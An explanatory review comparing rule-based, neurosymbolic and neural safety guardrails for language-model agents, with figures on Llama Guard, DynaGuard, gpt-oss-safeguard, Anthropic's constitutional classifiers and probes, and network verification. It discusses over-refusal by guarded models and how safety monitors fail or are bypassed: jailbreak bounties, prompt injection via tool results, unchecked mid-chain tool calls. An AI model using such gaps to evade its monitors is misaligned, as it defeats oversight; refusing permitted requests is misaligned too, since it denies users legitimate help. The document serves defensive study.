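# Neurosymbolic safety components and neural safety classifiers: interpretability, verifiability and performance

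## The two kinds of safety component and what is being compared

A guardrail is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions. Companies add guardrails to their products because the underlying model, usually a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text), can answer a harmful request or take a forbidden action even when instructed not to. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the model's input, output or both and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risk in them. For example, it might block a message or alter an answer to make it harmless.

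Engineers build guardrails in two broad ways. A neural safety classifier is a second network, trained on texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, that learns to label new ones. A rule-based guardrail computes its verdict from explicit statements, such as "refunds above $50 require approval". A growing number of designs combine the two, with networks supplying the facts and rules determining the verdict. Researchers call these designs neurosymbolic, because "symbolic" is the old name in AI for methods that work on explicit statements. The designs differ in what a person can inspect, what anyone can prove about them, and how often they get a case wrong.

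### Where a guardrail sits

An input guardrail screens the user's message before the main model runs, and an output guardrail screens the answer before it leaves the system. If the model is an agent, meaning it can call tools to do things like look up a booking, issue a refund or delete a file, a guardrail can also check each proposed call before the tool runs. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four intervention points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The tool's response is included because a web page or email that a tool fetches can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points, from startup to shutdown, at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate.

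Where a guardrail runs limits what it can prevent. A filter on the final answer cannot stop a refund that the agent issued three steps earlier. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* says that the company's input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle can call a tool without passing either check. The guide recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

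### Two rules for an airline agent

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025) is a test suite in which simulated customers talk to a customer-service agent. The agent's prompt includes the company's policy, the written requirements the agent has to follow. Two rules from the airline version serve as a running example: the agent may not cancel a flight already flown, and it may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks. Both rules come up in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study of fixed checks on agents.

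Only the agent enforces these rules. Cao (2026) points out in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the policy itself includes a warning that the booking system's API (the interface through which the agent's calls reach the database) does not check whether a cancellation or a compensation payment is allowed.

On paper the rules look alike, and a programmer could write both in the same form:

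```
forbid(cancel)      if  flown
forbid(compensate)  if  not asked
```

`flown` and `asked` are predicates, statements that are true or false of a case. `flown` means "at least one leg of this booking has already departed", and `asked` means "the customer has explicitly asked for compensation". Each line is a rule that links a predicate to a conclusion. The rules leave out grounding, the work of deciding from raw text or data whether a predicate holds, or how probable it is. Grounding `flown` requires the departure time and the current time, and someone still has to decide whether a flight counts as flown if it left without the passenger. Grounding `asked` means working out what a customer wants when they write "I missed my sister's wedding because of you, so what are you going to do about it?"

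A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The airline's written policy is less precise than the two lines above, which come close to being a specification. Cao found that one clause lets the agent issue a compensation certificate "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking, which leaves unclear whether the change is a precondition or just the usual order of events. Three language models each made four attempts at each of two tasks that depended on this clause. They mostly treated the change as a precondition and withheld the certificate, while the benchmark's answer key follows the lenient reading, and they passed one attempt of twelve on one task and none on the other. Cao regards both readings as defensible. A programmer who turns the clause into a rule has to pick one, which removes the vagueness, but if the choice is wrong, the guardrail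 will enforce the mistake every time.

Once rules are explicit, they can be checked with a solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true together, or whether one follows from others. Suppose the programmer adds a rule that permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and uses the solver to check whether any case is both permitted and forbidden. The solver will find one, such as a passenger who booked this morning, flew the first leg at noon and wants to cancel in the afternoon, without anyone having to think of that case beforehand. If the programmer then gives the ban priority, the solver can prove that no case with `flown` true ends in a permitted cancellation.

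That certificate is useful only if the solver is sound, meaning that every conclusion it certifies follows from the premises. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. If the airline's database lists a departed flight as still at the gate, the guardrail will allow the cancellation without making a logical error.

### How each design handles the two rules

Llama Guard, which Meta built by fine-tuning one of its own language models, is the best-known neural safety classifier. It takes in a conversation and predicts which of a list of harm categories applies. The usual categories cover harms like violence or hate, so a polite request to cancel a flight that has already departed fits none of them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes such classifiers as treating safety as a property of text in isolation. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases a computer's files.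 The classifier's verdict depends on the words around the command, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. An airline could train its own classifier on labelled transcripts, but if the departure time is not in the text, the classifier can base its score only on how conversations about departed flights tend to sound. A classifier is much better suited to the compensation rule, because with enough examples it can learn the many ways people ask for money without using the word.

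An LLM-as-a-judge is a general language model that receives the policy and the case in a prompt and returns a verdict. It needs no training data, and an engineer can add a rule by writing another sentence in the prompt. If the prompt includes the booking record and the current time, the judge can compare them, but it isn't guaranteed to do so correctly. It can apply all of the model's language ability to the compensation rule. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, object that a judge establishes the facts and works out what they imply in a single step. When the verdict is wrong, an engineer has trouble telling whether the judge got the facts wrong or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

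A symbolic guardrail computes its verdict from explicit rules or code, without a learned model. For the flown flight, this is a short check that runs before the cancellation tool. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) puts such a guardrail around the τ²-Bench airline agent. The guardrail uses the current records to check every call that would change the database against 16 deny rules, and it returns an ordinary tool error to the agent if the call is forbidden. A language model drafted the rules from the policy document in one pass beforehand, but it is not used to decide individual verdicts.

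This approach, in its current form, cannot enforce the compensation rule. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder substitute that code can enforce, blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A customer who writes "can I at least get a voucher for the hotel?" would then get no compensation.

In a neurosymbolic guardrail, the database grounds `flown`, a neural model grounds `asked`, and explicit rules combine the results. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, call the grounding half "Model as Sensor", in which the model turns text into proposed facts and a rule determines whether to accept each one. They also ask for evidence. For the airline, this means the model would have to return the sentence in which the customer asked for compensation, and ordinary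 code would check that this sentence occurs word for word in the transcript. The check catches requests the model has invented, but not requests it has misunderstood. The catalogue also distinguishes several kinds of failure, including a call that never returned, an "unclear" judgement and a fact that the logic leaves unknown. A guardrail that treated all of these as "the customer did not ask" would refuse compensation whenever the model timed out.

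Grounding can give a predicate a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Chatterji and colleagues take the probabilities that a language model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word and rescale them to add up to one. If the model assigns 0.30 to "True" and 0.10 to "False", the predicate's value is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, which is then used in evaluating the rules.

The line between the two designs is blurry. Hong and colleagues count a guardrail as neural if a language model either runs its checks or writes them, arguing that nobody can reason formally about either. But a model that takes part in every verdict poses a different risk from one that drafted the rules once, because a person can read and correct the draft before the guardrail is used.

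### Interpretability, auditability and verifiability

People often confuse interpretability, auditability and verifiability. Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a component gave its verdict. Auditability is how well an outsider can reconstruct, check and contest that verdict afterwards. Verifiability is the extent to which someone can prove that a stated property holds in all cases, whereas testing covers only some.

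The one-line check on flown flights scores well on interpretability and verifiability. But if it keeps no log, a customer who disputes last month's refusal has nothing to examine, because the database has changed since. Handschuh and colleagues require a coupled system to store every model answer with its date, prompt, inputs and model name, so that an auditor can replay the run. These records make the verdict of an LLM-as-a-judge fairly auditable, even though the reason for it remains hidden in billions of numerical weights.

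Explicit rules do not guarantee understanding either. An airline's fare conditions might grow over decades into a million lines of rules, with exceptions to exceptions. Employees could read any single line, but none could predict what all the rules together would do. A solver might still prove a particular property of the rules, or it might run out of time.

A small neural network might use a few hundred artificial neurons to turn three numbers (the fare, the age of the booking and the number of past refunds) into a fraud score. No one can say what the fortieth neuron stands for, but the network is small enough that a solver may be able to prove that for every fare below $50 and every permissible value of the other two numbers, the score stays under the level at which the airline blocks a refund. The network would then be opaque but have a proved property. The proof covers only that property,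 and someone must first state the property precisely. Hong and colleagues quote the requirement "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" from an existing benchmark, which can't be proved this way because the benchmark never explains "unsafe".

### Two errors and one threshold

A guardrail can fail in two ways. Unsafe compliance is when the system answers a harmful request or carries out a forbidden action, which is a false negative if "positive" means "flagged as unsafe". Over-refusal is when it refuses a legitimate request or blocks a permitted action, which is a false positive. For example, refunding a flown flight is unsafe compliance, and turning away a customer who did ask for compensation is over-refusal. The unsafe compliance rate is measured over harmful cases and the over-refusal rate over legitimate ones, so their sum is not very informative.

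Most learned components produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold that turns it into a verdict. Suppose the airline's model estimates the probability of `asked` in ten conversations in which the agent wants to offer compensation. The six customers who asked score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and the four who did not score 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. If the guardrail permits offers from 0.50 upwards, it blocks an offer to one customer who asked and permits an offer to one who did not. Raising the threshold to 0.65 prevents all improper offers but blocks offers to two customers who asked. Lowering it to 0.35 permits offers to all six who asked, but also to two who did not. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error because the two groups' scores overlap, and only better grounding can separate them.

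Operators face this trade-off daily. When a guardrail blocks legitimate content, Microsoft advises testing different severity settings. In an extreme case, Chatterji and colleagues simply put a safety policy into a model's prompt. Unsafe compliance fell to zero, but the model refused or needlessly limited a third of the harmless requests.

Rules that check language also face this trade-off. If an airline adds "voucher", "refund" and "money back" to its keyword check, it will turn away fewer customers who asked, but it will also unlock the tool for a customer who writes "I don't want a voucher, I want an apology". The check for flown flights avoids this problem because a departure time is either in the past or in the future. Where there is a threshold, the right place to set it depends on how serious each error is. Chatterji and colleagues consider unsafe compliance more serious because it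 can enable real harm. An airline would weigh a lost fare against an annoyed customer.

### From expert systems to guardrails

Explicit rules came first. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that used several hundred hand-written rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It could display the rules behind a recommendation. Companies followed in the 1980s, including Digital Equipment Corporation, which used a system called XCON to configure computer orders. As XCON's rules grew into the thousands, keeping them consistent took a whole team. Online services of the 1990s relied on much simpler lists of banned words. In 1996, AOL's filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity.

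Learned moderation was the response to that brittleness. By 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offered publishers a network trained on many human ratings to score comments for toxicity. Llama Guard extended the approach to conversations with language models in 2023.

Attempts to combine the two traditions predate both products. In the early 1990s Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik used hand-written rules to set the starting weights of a neural network and then trained it on examples. In 2007 Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced ProbLog, the language PL-Guard runs on, which attaches probabilities to logical facts.

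From 2023, developers again began putting rules around language models, using toolkits such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. In NeMo Guardrails, developers write permitted dialogue flows in a small programming language, while Guardrails AI checks a model's output against a specified format. Dong and colleagues classed both toolkits, along with Llama Guard, as neurosymbolic systems of the simplest, loosely coupled kind. They found that NeMo and Llama Guard depended on learned components, whereas Guardrails AI was mainly symbolic but could call classifiers. The spread of agents gave rules a new use, because code can check a tool call's name and arguments without interpreting a conversation.

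### The opening claims

Advocates of symbolic guardrails ask which actions an operator can rule out altogether, even when someone is attacking the system. Hong and colleagues argue that this matters because training and neural guardrails only make a forbidden action less likely, and a single leaked patient database or irreversible payment can do severe damage. Supporters of neurosymbolic designs want some of that rigour for policies that depend on language. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques in AI, holds that neither rules alone nor learning alone can handle the complexity of human language, and Chatterji and colleagues claim that separating grounding from reasoning lets people see where a verdict came from.

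One argument for learned components is that much of what a policy forbids, as in the compensation rule, depends on what people mean. Rules can check for this only by relying on a neural network, which may misread the conversation, or by using a crude substitute. The rules are also hard to write. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified specification as the bottleneck. They found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to meaning without making the agent less useful. Handschuh and colleagues, who build rule engines themselves, report cases in which a language model alone performed as well as the hybrid or better.

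## How neural safety classifiers decide and how well they do

A neural safety classifier learns from labelled examples, so its developers don't have to define "asking for compensation" or "helping to plan a crime" in terms a program could check. But the definition it learns is encoded in its weights, where nobody can read it. Engineers therefore learn most of what they know about a classifier by measuring how often it is wrong.

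### Llama Guard, step by step

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built its classifier. The team started with six categories of harm, including criminal planning, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm, and wrote a short description of what counts under each. They then took users' opening messages from an Anthropic dataset, generated answers with one of Meta's models, and asked Meta's red team (staff who look for ways to make a model misbehave) to label every message and answer, which produced 13,997 labelled pairs. The categories differ greatly in size, with 3,915 messages under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm. The team used three quarters of the pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and kept the rest for testing.

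The classifier receives the categories with their descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, and the format for the answer. Its first word is either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to "unsafe" as the first word.

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot how to get a knife through security, and the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.83. If that is above the operator's threshold, ordinary code acts on the verdict, for instance by sending a refusal or forwarding the conversation to an employee. A reviewer can see the score, the category code and its description, but the output doesn't show which words mattered or why the score was 0.83 and not 0.6.

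Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can edit them without retraining. To prepare the model for this, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that a training text violated from the list and changed the text's label to "safe", so that the correct answer depended on the list. Such training doesn't always carry over to new policies. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that classifiers often learn to map surface patterns to fixed labels, in which case a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. *SingGuard* extends the approach of Inan and colleagues by pairing the same training content with many policies, some with edited rules and some with new ones, and recomputing the correct label for each.

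Inan and colleagues report results as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. The area summarises the trade-off between the two across all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for user messages and 0.953 for answers, against 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. This comparison favours Llama Guard because the labels follow Meta's categories. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. On ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot and was not used to train either system, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588.

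### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A company's own rules rarely look like Meta's six categories. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) collected rules such as "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days" and combined them into 40,000 different policies for training. Their test set pairs each of 543 conversations with a policy, and these policies have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91. The classifier must decide whether the agent broke any rule in the policy.

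Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, got an F1 score of 13.1% on this test. F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), and a classifier that raised no false alarms but caught only 7% of violations would score about the same. The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard scored 73.1%. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, scored 70.1% when prompted with the policy, and Qwen3-8B, the open model on which DynaGuard was built, scored 60.7%.

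The team that built DynaGuard also built the test. To run Llama Guard 3 on it, they had to put the whole policy into a single custom category called "Policy Violations", which is very different from how Meta trained the model. The gap to GPT-4o-mini is small, and GPT-4o-mini was a weak model even in 2025. Training the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data gave a more informative result. The model scored 33.3% on the policy test when trained only on conventional safety data, and 75.4% when trained only on the policy data. On WildGuard, a conventional test of harmful content, the safety data gave the higher score, 79.6% compared with 68.0% for the policy data. A larger mixture of both gave 71.8% on the policy test and 74.5% on WildGuard. Reading a policy therefore seems to be a separate skill that a model learns from seeing many policies rather than from more examples of harm.

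DynaGuard can write out its reasoning before the verdict, or give the verdict first and add an explanation on request. Skipping the reasoning lowered its score on the policy test by only 0.6 points. The explanations can also help the guarded model correct itself. Hoover and colleagues had a small model, Ministral-8B, answer prompts with exact instructions about format and rewrite any answer that a classifier flagged. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8% with DynaGuard's explanations and fell to 56.8% with Llama Guard 3.

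OpenAI released a similar pair of models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The operator supplies a written policy, and the model reasons through it before labelling the content. The operator can change the policy by rewriting the text, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for developers who lack enough labelled examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

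*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports OpenAI's hardest test, which gives a model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. The 120b model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model. On ToxicChat, with a single short policy, the 120b model's F1 score was 79.3%, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0%.

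The written reasoning gives a reviewer far more to read than a category code does. But OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply, and even a rationale without such errors may not show how the model reached its verdict. The reasoning also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes starts showing the user an answer before Safety Reasoner has finished, stepping in later if necessary. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, a trade-press article, OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

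### Classifiers trained from a constitution

Anthropic keeps the written policy but uses it to generate training data instead of applying it at run time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and restricts acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions for each entry, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates variations of these examples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them. The team adds ordinary harmless requests and trains one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer.

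The output classifier produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. This lets users read the answer while the model is still writing it, but it also makes the guardrail depend on the code around the classifier. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

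Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. The guardrail could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

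The paper's results come from different versions of the system. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype trained to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got even half-detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for anyone to deploy it.

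The team trained a later, more practical version only on the chemical-weapons constitution. It blocked over 95% of attack attempts of kinds held out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so covering more subjects led to more refusals.

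Anyone can read the constitution to learn what the classifier is supposed to do, but in a given case the classifier shows only a score for each token. These scores indicate where in the answer the problem began. Changing the policy requires editing the constitution, generating new data and retraining the classifier. This needs no human labeling, but it takes longer than editing a prompt.

### Probes on the model's own activations

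While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, training finds one weight for each activation and a constant *b*, and the probe computes

```
z = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ... + b
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

If two activations are 1.5 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −1, and *b* = −1, then *z* = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain, and later turned them into safety monitors.

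Probes add little computation because they use activations that the guarded model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's first paper, estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

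Simple probes can be surprisingly good. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained them on synthetic text to recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real conversations unlike the training data, their average AUROC was above 0.91, which means a probe would score a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models used as monitors did about as well.

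Scoring an answer while the model is writing it makes training harder, because the label covers the whole exchange but the harm may come only at the end. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most of the weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores highest for harm, so the shared opening hardly counts. They also average *z* over 16 tokens, which makes a single high value less likely to stop the answer. For example, if four tokens have values of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third alone would score 0.99 and stop the answer, but the average is −1, which gives 0.27.

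A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifier did. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone.

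Of all these designs, a probe gives a reviewer the least information about its decisions. The reviewer can see the weights, but a weight of 0.03 on one activation out of thousands means nothing to a person, and the output contains no category or reason. A new policy requires new labels and a new fit, as does a new version of the guarded model, because its activations will differ. Once the labels exist, fitting is quick because a probe has so few weights.

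### Anthropic's four systems compared

Anthropic's 2026 system uses a probe to screen every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the Haiku classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. The first has separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 design. The second uses a single "exchange" classifier, which scores the answer together with the user's message. The third, a cascade, runs a low-compute exchange classifier first and a better one on whatever the first flags. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

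| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. The improvement in refusal rate is less impressive than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary compares 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, which came from a different version on different traffic. In the table, the final system refuses somewhat less often than the separate classifiers and somewhat more often than the other two systems.

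The attack results also need careful interpretation. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the cascade, a quarter of the rate for the separate classifiers. But even at the older rate, they would have been expected to find only 3.7, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The questions and payments also changed between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert testers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

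Nearly all of the figures in this field come from developers testing their own products. DynaGuard comes from outside Meta and compares several companies' classifiers, but it also promotes a competing classifier.

### The case for learned classifiers

The main argument for neural classifiers is that they can respond to meaning. The survey *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) says that keyword lists and similar filters are fast and easy to interpret but often miss context, paraphrases and new attacks. Anthropic's results support the argument on context. The exchange classifier, which sees the question along with the answer, let through fewer than half as many high-risk attacks per attempt as the separate classifiers did. The 95% detection rate from 2025 suggests that neural classifiers can also handle paraphrases, since the attempts included rewordings that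 the classifiers had never seen in training.

There is less evidence on how well classifiers work across languages. Anthropic's training data includes translations, but Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on English labels and don't guarantee its performance in other languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on exam questions, which provide little direct evidence of how well it classifies content. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 84.4% in French and 60.2% in Yoruba. A classifier built on a model with such a gap will probably also perform unevenly across languages.

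With a learned classifier, the operator also doesn't have to write a formal policy. Anthropic's constitution includes the entry "Explaining high-school chemistry", and those few words were enough because a language model could turn them into thousands of examples. In a formal policy, a predicate for high-school chemistry would, like `asked`, be hard to ground without a learned model.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that reads a written policy, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. If the hardest judgements benefit most from examples, then the written policy leaves out some of what moderators know.

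### Long policies, thresholds and unfamiliar text

Critics argue that classifiers lose track of long policies. OpenAI's 46.3% seems to support them, although a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that was right 95% of the time on each of 15 independent policies would get all of them right for only 46% of texts. Hoover and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3 fell as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. To get reliable labels for their own training data, they had GPT-4o check one rule at a time, because general models do best that way.

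Training on many policies reduces the problem, as the jump in DynaGuard's scores shows. Checking each rule separately would reduce it further, but a policy with 40 rules would then need 40 model calls per message. Some rules should be checked with ordinary code instead of a classifier. One of the test's examples requires the agent to connect a customer to a person after the customer has said "representative" four times, but not before, and a few lines of code can do that count without error.

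Another complaint is about calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 are unsafe. Most operators care more about how a threshold chosen on test data will perform on their own traffic, which is often unpredictable. Anthropic set both the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on live traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

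Refusals are also spread unevenly across users, which an average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe also did worse on harmless science questions. A chemistry student may therefore be refused far more often than the latest system's average of one in 2,000 exchanges. Even at that average rate, most refusals affect innocent people when real attacks are rare. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are real attempts to build a weapon and the classifier catches them all. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it blocks 500 exchanges, of which 490 are harmless.

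Operators can reset the threshold for their own traffic, and Anthropic reduced false positives by greatly expanding the part of its constitution that describes harmless content. Neither step removes the trade-off, but a company worried about mass-casualty weapons may reasonably accept 490 unnecessary refusals.

The last common complaint is that classifiers do worse on text unlike their training data. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.945 on Meta's test to 0.626 on ToxicChat, but unfamiliar text may not explain the whole drop. The measure also depends on the proportion of texts that are unsafe, and the two rival services also got their lowest scores on ToxicChat. In Hoover and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3's F1 scores ranged from 45.8% to 88.8% across six conventional safety benchmarks. Some of that spread arises because the benchmarks define harm differently,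 but GPT-4o-mini scored 63.6% on the benchmark where Llama Guard 3 scored 45.8%.

Adapting a classifier to new text takes fairly little data. Inan and colleagues raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's test set from 0.837 to 0.872, above OpenAI's own service, by adding OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each to the prompt. When trained further on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the data to match an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. But the classifier's scores look as confident on the new text as before, so someone has to notice the change and collect labelled examples before either method can be used.

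## What can be proved about a neural classifier

Tests show how a classifier behaves only on the texts tested. Attackers will try others, so an operator would like a guarantee that covers every text of a certain kind. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so mathematicians can prove properties of it, and they have done so for networks whose inputs are physical quantities. Advocates of symbolic guardrails, including Hong and colleagues, nevertheless often claim that only explicit rules can provide such a guarantee. For text, much of the difficulty is in stating what to prove.

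### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice on inputs that fall between the tested ones.

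Guy Katz and colleagues tackled this problem in *Reluplex* (2017). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 artificial neurons of a type called ReLU, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it isn't, so each neuron is in one of two modes. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which standard software solves quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of modes, a 91-digit number, so there are too many to check one by one.

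Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It first solves the linear equations, ignoring the link between each neuron's input and output, and then repairs the neurons where the two don't match. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each of a neuron's modes, only after repairing that neuron five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the limits on the others often determined their modes as well. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input in the range violates the property.

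Katz and colleagues proved, for all 42 networks they checked, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on four more. A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, was false for 35 networks. This behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results are not guaranteed to be sound, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge.

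Some neural components can therefore be verified, not just symbolic ones. These proofs were possible because the networks were tiny and an engineer could write "directly ahead" as a range of angles.

### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or produce an input that violates it. The best tools now work mainly by bounding, which means they take a range of inputs and calculate a range that is sure to contain every output the network can produce from them.

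A tool that bounds each neuron separately can overestimate the range of a network's output. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each output *x*, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the tool uses only the fact that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between −1 and 1. If it splits the input range in half and checks each half separately, the bounds shrink to −0.5 and 0.5. Better tools track how neurons depend on each other, but they also split hard problems into cases, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

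*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now have a limit of 116 seconds each. The 94% success rate does not apply to neural networks in general, because researchers, including the teams that build the tools, propose the problems, and a set enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it.

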